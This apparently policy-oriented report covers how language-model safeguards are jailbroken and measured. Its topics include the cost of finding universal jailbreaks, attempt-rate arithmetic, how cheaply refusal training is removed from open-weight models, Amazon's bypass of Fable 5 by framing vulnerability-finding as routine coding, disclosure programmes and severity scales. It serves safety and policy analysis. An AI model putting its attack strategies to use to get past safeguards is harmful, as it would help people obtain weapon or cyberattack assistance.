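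That month Anthropic also had to repair a bypass that researchers at Amazon had reported. Within about two and a half weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the repair made the service worse for programmers who had never tried to jailbreak anything. The older Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead, although the programmers are paying for a better model. Anthropic did not publish a figure for how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

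A safeguard with a safety margin also blocks some harmless requests, and how many it blocks depends on the subject. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a type of misuse is easier to guard against when the same knowledge has few harmless uses. Few people need detailed advice on dangerous biological viruses for their work, whereas every programmer looks for bugs.

### What it costs to break a model

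AISI measures the strength of safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to defeat them. It searched for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding one took 10 minutes in the first system, because a publicly known weakness still worked, but the second required inventing a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

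This was a large improvement in half a year, but it was seen in only two systems, on one of the best-defended subjects. Progress was much slower for some other systems and for most other kinds of misuse. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the cost in dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models in the week of July 13. They built attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67, most of them adapted from public sources. They chose 1,000 combinations at random, and experts put together another 500. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

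| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The dollar figures are the cost of an automated search with FAR.AI's own tools, not market prices, and an attacker would first have to build similar tools. An expert could probably spend less, since the experts' attacks succeeded much more often than the random ones. The figure for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. Finding no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts shows that they are rare but doesn't rule them out, so Timm and colleagues estimated the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find one if any exist.

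The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. This is a serious omission because AISI had announced an automated attack of this kind in February 2026, and it produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The $14,000 is good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist common attacks, but it is little guide to what a skilled team would have to spend.

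FAR.AI and AISI both think that weak safeguards mostly reflect how little a company has invested in them. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class that other developers already defend against. Grok's history fits this. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. Differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the differences in resistance, so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models do.

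Gray Swan measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Its attacks come from contests in which people adapt their prompts, so it covers some of what FAR.AI left out. In its November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates depend on who attacks and what they ask for, so the contest rates aren't directly comparable with those from Gray Swan's standard tests.

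### Fifty attempts or five

GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% failure rate in Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, meaning each attempt to get past its safeguards had a 1.4% chance of success. If attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 7% with five attempts and about 51% with 50 (1 − 0.986^50).

The table below gives the same calculation for three models on the chemical weapons test.

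| Model | One attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 7% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 11% | 69% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Limiting the number of attempts can help more than improving the safeguards. If OpenAI halved Astra's failure rate to 0.7%, someone making 50 attempts would still have about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once. If it kept the rate at 1.4% but closed the account after five attempts, the chance would fall to 7%.

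Banning accounts works only if attackers can't easily get new ones. Ten accounts with five attempts each are as good as one account with fifty, and criminals already trade in accounts. How well a ban works therefore depends mostly on how difficult and expensive it is to replace the account.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Suppose 1.4% of prompts always work against a model and the others never do. Sending the same failing prompt 50 times would then achieve nothing, but anyone who found a working prompt could reuse it until the developer noticed. Attackers also learn from their failures and from each other. In FAR.AI's test, about 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the attacks that experts put together.

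The November contest also suggests that success depends heavily on the person. Participants succeeded on 2.8% of attempts overall, but about three-quarters of them never succeeded. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance, someone who sent only ten would have had about a three-quarters chance of never succeeding, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Some people probably gave up almost at once, but a small number of skilled people must also have had a much better chance than the rest.

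So the 51% is probably too high for a beginner who keeps rewording the same request and too low for an expert. But each attempt makes either of them easier to notice.

### What changes when the developer keeps the system

A person attacking a hosted model has no physical access to the machine it runs on, unlike the console owner Microsoft had in mind when it designed the Xbox One. Every failed attempt also passes through the developer's servers.

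The developer can also repair the safeguards for all its users at once. iPhone owners could keep a jailbreak by avoiding updates, but when Anthropic deployed its new classifier, nobody could stay on the old one. A hosted model also has no equivalent of a boot ROM flaw, because the developer can replace any part of the system.

Device makers had a much clearer idea of what a correct repair was than model developers do. When Apple fixes a flaw in the kernel, the exploit stops working and properly written apps keep working. A model developer has no exact rule for identifying harmful requests, so it has to guess where the boundary is. Whenever it moves that boundary to stop a new jailbreak, it may also block harmless requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it will have to keep making such repairs.

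A model developer can accept only so many false positives, because programmers who run into too many can switch to a competitor. Microsoft did not have this problem when it strengthened the Xbox's signature checks, because licensed games still ran.

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 under the June export-control order only because it controlled the model centrally. No one could have suspended a model that customers had already downloaded.

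### When the user holds the weights

Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position to a console owner but faces far fewer obstacles. A console contains a processor designed to prevent tampering by its owner, while a downloaded model is a file on a computer the user already controls. The user can leave out the classifiers, and the developer can't see failed attempts or close an account.

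Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote the framework below for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) points out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. The developer can release a corrected version, but only users who choose to install it get the correction, and somebody who wants harmful answers has no reason to install it.

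Most users don't need the skill to remove the safeguards because, as Tse and colleagues note, one capable team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone else to download. Device jailbreaks spread the same way, but the flaw in the first Nintendo Switch disappeared from newly made consoles, whereas people can keep copying a model file indefinitely.

Running the largest open models takes expensive computers, and altering them also takes expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore think that well-resourced groups present most of the risk from the most capable open models. But other people may get access to an altered model through a paid service, without owning such computers.

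Open weights also have advantages. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone. Researchers can study a model's internals, as AISI does, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can use open models to look for flaws without depending on "closed providers", in practice a few American suppliers. Z.AI has a commercial interest in arguing for open weights, but the framework is frank about the dangers and says that open models should have to meet a stricter standard than closed ones because nobody can add safeguards later.

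### How durable are built-in safeguards?

Once the weights are public, the developer can rely only on safeguards inside the model, and so far these have been weak. In December 2025 AISI reported that people could cheaply remove refusal training with basic techniques. In July 2026 it tested two leading Chinese open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that their safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal.

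Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that impressive results can mislead, because a safeguard may survive thousands of training steps that an attacker may be able to run in minutes for tens of dollars. The paper also found only one leading open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by trying to train it for harmful purposes. Outsiders can't tell whether the other developers ran such tests privately.

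Defences have also been hard to compare because each study used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) was an attempt to fix this with a common set of tests, and it covered 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering.

The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In principle, removing a model's refusals can't release knowledge it never had. Tse and colleagues call this filtering one of the most durable defences available, and cite studies in which it did not harm performance on unrelated tasks. But they add that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it during the conversation.

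Two findings from October 2026 make filtering look less dependable. AISI concluded that filtering was effective and selective in open models that work with proteins, but might not survive further training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined an earlier result in which filtered language models had been slow to regain dangerous abilities. It showed that changing the mathematical form of an unfiltered model's parameters could produce much the same resistance with few resources. The slow recovery in the earlier study may therefore have had little to do with the missing information.

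Filtering training data may still help against people who can't retrain a model, at least until someone else retrains it and publishes the result. It seems better suited to biology than to cybersecurity. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but programmers need much of the same knowledge about software that attackers do.

Since no built-in safeguard is reliable, the most important decision is whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test what a determined group could get out of the model with its safeguards removed, and publish the weights only if the results would be acceptable. They also suggest releasing models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving it first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through its own servers, and finally to everyone as a download. The delay gave defenders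 some time to prepare, but it did not restrict the model once anyone could download it.

### How far behind are open models?

A model without effective safeguards is dangerous only if it is capable enough to help someone do harm. AISI's July 2026 study compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, attempting each five times. The best open model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, did about as well as the leading closed models from four months earlier. AISI also simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

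AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in general ability. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, so an attacker who chose it would be trading some capability for a lower price.

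The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so real attacks would be harder. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so they may be more capable than the tests showed. The measured gap is also weak evidence of how far open models trail the latest closed ones. In April 2026, two of these closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen, and AISI did not know how soon open models would match them.

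### The weakest model that will do

A flaw in the Wii didn't help the owner of a locked PlayStation 3, because the Wii couldn't run PlayStation games. But someone who wants help with a crime can use any company's model that is capable enough. If one refuses, they can try another, so they only need to get past the safeguards of the most poorly protected one.

FAR.AI's main reason to worry about its results is that attackers can switch to a weaker model. Two of the four models it tested resisted every attack, but that helps little if an attacker can break a third for $58. The developer of a weak hosted model can still add the defences that others use, and close accounts in the meantime. An attacker who uses an open model avoids both measures, though the model may be less capable.

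A much weaker model is enough for some tasks. When Anthropic investigated the June bypass of Fable 5, it found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Blocking such requests on Fable 5 inconveniences defenders and does little to stop attackers. Strong safeguards do the most good on tasks that only the best models can do, such as the more advanced cyberattacks that Mythos 5 can carry out.

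Criminals already appear to be choosing open models. Forum members had begun turning to them by 2025, when jailbreaks of the main chatbots stopped lasting. In July 2026, researchers told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026) that open models were approaching the cyber abilities of the leading closed ones, which gave attackers more options outside monitored services. They also said underground markets were selling jailbroken and custom models.

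On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen largely because of widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. An earlier NCSC assessment had predicted that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open models rather than build their own.

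The NCSC's warning is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show how much of the rise those models caused. The agency did not separate their effect from that of resold accounts, and some of the hacking software was originally made for defenders. It also said that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new kinds of weakness, were easy to detect and were nearly all preventable with ordinary good practice.

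If attackers can always wait for an open model to catch up, safeguards on the best closed models mainly delay them. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use a new capability, for example to find and repair flaws in their own software, before criminals can get it cheaply. The buffer helps only if defenders use it, and four to seven months is short for an organisation that takes a year to replace an old system.

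## How are model jailbreaks reported, and who judges how serious they are?

A developer can repair a hosted model's safeguards within weeks once it learns that somebody has got past them. It may notice the attack in its own records, or the person who found the jailbreak may report it. Apple has published rules for reporting serious iPhone flaws and may pay $2 million or more for a report, but a chatbot's developer may have no procedure for receiving a report that the chatbot explained how to make a chemical weapon.

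Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) give the fullest account of the problems with jailbreak reporting in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that tested four leading models in July 2026. They complain that most developers don't accept jailbreak reports, and that those that do usually demand secrecy and decide for themselves how serious each report is.

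### Where a finder can go

In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which makes Grok) explicitly excluded jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, which covered ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that lets one customer into another's account.

Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it was illegal in their country. Neither option has room to describe a method that works on a whole class of questions, and Google doesn't promise to act on either kind of report.

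SpaceXAI accepts jailbreak reports by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling him, but FAR.AI still found dozens of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 the following July.

Gleave has contacts at many leading developers, but even he describes mixed results. The companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, and they set their own timetables for fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people they knew inside a company to get a finding noticed, which most researchers can't do.

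Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because they fear lawsuits. A developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about a danger, and legal scholars warned in 2024 that such a record could help somebody prove negligence. The evidence that this fear keeps companies silent is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. That suggests OpenAI worries about liability, but it is one of the two companies that accept reports.

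### What the bounties pay for

When OpenAI launched its first bounty programme in 2023, it asked researchers to report problems with the model's behaviour through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI now pays for some jailbreaks, but still not through its main programme.

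| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological misuse | $50,000 | Private, with a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty | Private, with a secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | None | Open to anyone |
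| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful behaviour by AI agents and similar problems, but not jailbreaks | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Ordinary security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | Public |

OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The journalist Tom Quinn reported its top reward. OpenAI also raised the reward for a universal jailbreak in its private Bio Bounty from $25,000 to $50,000, and made the temporary contest a permanent programme.

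OpenAI's larger increase, in November 2026, was for ordinary security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI will therefore pay over three times as much for the worst flaw in its software as for a jailbreak that defeats its protections against biological weapons.

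This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI cares less about weapons. The price of a flaw also depends on how hard it is to find, and experts can still find jailbreaks quickly. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and $50,000 would be very good pay for that time. Sony offered the same amount as its minimum for a critical flaw in the PlayStation 4. But anyone able to defeat OpenAI's biological safeguards could do far more damage than somebody with a hacked PlayStation, and might find a buyer who would pay more than OpenAI does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that people who find jailbreaks may sell them on a black market if they have no well-paid legitimate alternative.

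### Secrecy without an end date

Both private programmes require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's bars participants from discussing any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the jailbreak has been fixed. OpenAI's covers the prompts, the model's answers, the findings and all communications. Coordinated disclosure of device flaws lets the finder publish eventually, but these agreements set no date for publication.

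Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. They quote Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign away the right to speak in order to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some capable people don't sign these agreements. Most of the reaction on Hacker News to OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 was critical, and one commenter with relevant interests said the agreement was "a lot to ask".

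Developers have a better reason for secrecy than console makers had. If a model gives instructions for making a pathogen, those instructions are still dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let the agreements cover harmful answers and complete prompts. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers earlier. This would keep the dangerous details secret while letting outsiders learn that the safeguards had failed and how long the fix took.

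Anthropic's cyber programme already works much like this. Anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an agreement, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open here because it needed to look credible on this subject, as a reported cyber jailbreak had just led the US government to force Fable 5 off the market. They don't think the reason is that cyberattacks are a greater danger than biological weapons.

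### The shutdown of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

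On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon's decision to go to the government surprised people because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved the restrictions soon afterwards.

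Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had heard nothing about such a threat before then.

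The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict what a company may send abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. This was the first time the US had used export controls this way against an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

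On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the group as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove calls the result a truce and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have disliked a continuing risk of the government switching off the company's products.

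### What had Amazon found?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify security flaws in software by presenting the work as routine programming. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the abilities of Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached that level, so the government didn't regard the others as national security threats. Another source complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. On this account, the government would not have intervened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when it first heard about it.

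Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws were minor, already known and within reach of other public models. Its later tests supported this, as eight other models could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The company argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process based on technical facts.

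Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Moussouris, who appears to have been the only outside expert to read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used existing software with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. She considered their requests ordinary defensive work. Security teams need a model that can repair faulty code, explain the repair and check that it works, and she argued that no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse for defenders.

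She had seen similar harm before. In 2013 an international agreement on export controls covered hacking software so broadly that it accidentally restricted the people who report and fix flaws. She later helped negotiate exemptions for them.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop. Moussouris says her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much they valued the model than of what the report contained. CyberScoop also quotes Senator Mark Warner, who questioned whether the order was really about security, given the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Earlier that year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

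Anthropic had the better argument about what Amazon had demonstrated. But weaker models could find the same flaws, so Amazon's test was too easy to show whether the technique would also unlock the abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had. The government had good reason to ask for a harder test, and perhaps for a short pause while somebody ran it, but much less reason to cut off a product that, by Anthropic's count, had hundreds of millions of users.

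The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agreed that there had been no real jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the government asked. On this view, a government that declares an emergency deserves some deference, and its claims can be examined afterwards. That is reasonable if the company learns what the emergency is, but Anthropic says the order gave no specific details.

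Anthropic blocked nearly all of the behaviour within three weeks, so Moussouris was wrong that nobody could do much about it. But she was right that blocking it would have drawbacks, since the new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming. In July, after Fable 5 had returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that got in the way of defenders.

### Anthropic's severity scale

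Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Security teams have long rated software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but it works poorly for language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, and found that the scores hardly varied between types of attack. Such similar scores don't help a developer decide which attack to fix first. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* was an earlier attempt at a score designed for jailbreaks.

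In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

The level depends on scores for four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. Breadth is how many targets or tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

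The grader adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can then raise but not lower. For example, the grader might raise it if the model had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if no repair was likely soon. If capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Amazon's finding shows how the scale works. The scores below are estimates based on the published accounts.

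| Criterion | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and could produce the same demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, in both existing and newly written code | Above zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | Prompting took little skill, but producing working code took some manual effort | Middling |
| Discoverability | It was easy to find, and the press had described it within days | Highest |

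The result is CJS-0 because capability gain was graded zero, which makes the other criteria irrelevant. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris similarly thought the technique was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

A government official could use the same scale and disagree. If the official suspected that the technique would also work on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, they would score capability gain above zero. The technique's simplicity, which does not affect Anthropic's result, would then be a reason for alarm. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have seen where they disagreed and what test might settle it, but the scale alone would not have settled the matter.

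Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a model had found it that month, when nothing else could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

This is a sensible way to measure how much danger a jailbreak adds, but a jailbreak's severity then depends on what other companies have released. If a competitor published an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would become less serious on Anthropic's scale, although nobody would be safer. The best open models are four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that scored highly at a model's launch might score zero within a year.

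### Other scales

CNAS had proposed a different scale on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Two of its four criteria closely match Anthropic's: the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks and the range of requests it works on. The third is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, which CNAS calls depth, is whether the jailbreak works for only one exchange, for a whole conversation, or for an AI agent working on a long task. Anthropic doesn't score depth separately, though it matters more as people use models to carry out entire attacks.

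In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the system rates a jailbreak by how much capability it provides, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. These are close to three of Anthropic's criteria, which isn't surprising because Anthropic is a founding member. It started the Forum in 2023 with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year, according to the Forum's *Publications*.

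The proposals differ more in who would use them. Anthropic will use its scale to decide how quickly to respond to a report, and says it will start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. CNAS wants jailbreaks graded by two US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI, which already tests AI models. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and decide when the public could learn of it. The government's response would depend on the grade, and could range from asking for a repair to cutting off public access.

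### Developers grading their own flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have an incentive to play down the jailbreaks they grade. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing doesn't want to announce a universal jailbreak. The grading rubrics are often secret and differ between companies, so one company may treat a finding as an emergency while another shows little interest in it.

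Device makers also judged the flaws that hackers reported to them, and Apple still decides what each one is worth. But a hacker could film an iPhone running unapproved software, and Apple couldn't plausibly deny that the exploit worked. A model's developer can agree that the safeguards failed and still say the answer was harmless. An outsider needs expert knowledge of biology or computer security to challenge that claim, and may have signed an agreement not to discuss the jailbreak.

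In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic graded a finding about its own product as minor while it was losing business over the finding. But it also named the weaker models that could do the same thing, so other people could check part of its claim. Moussouris agreed with its conclusion, though Anthropic had chosen her as the reader. The statement that CAISI, a government agency, considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" is Anthropic's summary of the agency's view.

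Government graders would have different biases. If Warner's suspicion was right, officials might exaggerate a jailbreak's severity to punish a company they disliked. The NSA, which breaks into foreign computers as part of its work, could have its own uses for a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. Developers may report fewer problems if they think a report could get their product taken offline. One person told Axios that the June order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid conflict with the White House. Companies could do that by fixing jailbreaks faster or by not reporting them.

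Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep grading jailbreaks for now, but with more outside scrutiny. They want each company to publish a rubric detailed enough for a specialist to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would publish how often it did so. These changes would require no new institution or law. They would help most with the disputes FAR.AI describes, in which a developer accepts that a jailbreak works but not that it matters.

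### One jailbreak, several companies

Kate Temkin could report the Switch's boot ROM flaw to a single chip maker, Nvidia, which could warn its other customers. Different companies' chatbots have no such common supplier, but one jailbreak may still work on many of them. CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, published a note about jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. It rated them low severity on their own, but thought the danger was greater because they affected so many services. Several of the companies changed their products in response. The note shows that an existing body can coordinate the disclosure of jailbreaks, at least fairly mild ones.

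Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do this routinely. It would check each finder's identity and grade reports by a common standard. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, then give the developers a limited time to fix the problem. Afterwards it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund the developers had contributed to. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took.

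Parts of this system already exist. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. It will help only if developers respond to those reports. Frontier Model Forum members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use that agreement.

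A harder problem is deciding when a jailbreak is fixed. A patch to the iPhone's kernel closes a defined flaw, but Anthropic's new classifier still misses the technique in Amazon's report up to 1% of the time, and might miss a modified version more often. A finder who had to wait for a complete fix might never be able to publish. A set deadline, such as the 90 days fail0verflow gave for the Switch flaw, would avoid arguments over whether blocking the technique 99% of the time is enough.

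OpenAI objected in 2023 because of this difficulty, and Google objects for the same reason today. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that repairs don't have to take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The quick repair of Fable 5 supports their argument, but it also affected harmless programming, which supports the companies' view that a jailbreak isn't an ordinary bug.

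A published jailbreak may work indefinitely on downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but keeping it secret offers limited protection because anyone with a copy can usually remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. Developers who haven't yet fixed their hosted models most need a delay before publication.

A clearinghouse would also be a target for theft by criminals and foreign governments, because it would hold working jailbreaks for some of the world's most capable models. The DarkSword kit ended up on GitHub even though its users had tried to keep it secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have the clearinghouse check the people who submit jailbreaks, but it would have to be at least as careful about its own staff and about who could see the reports inside each company.
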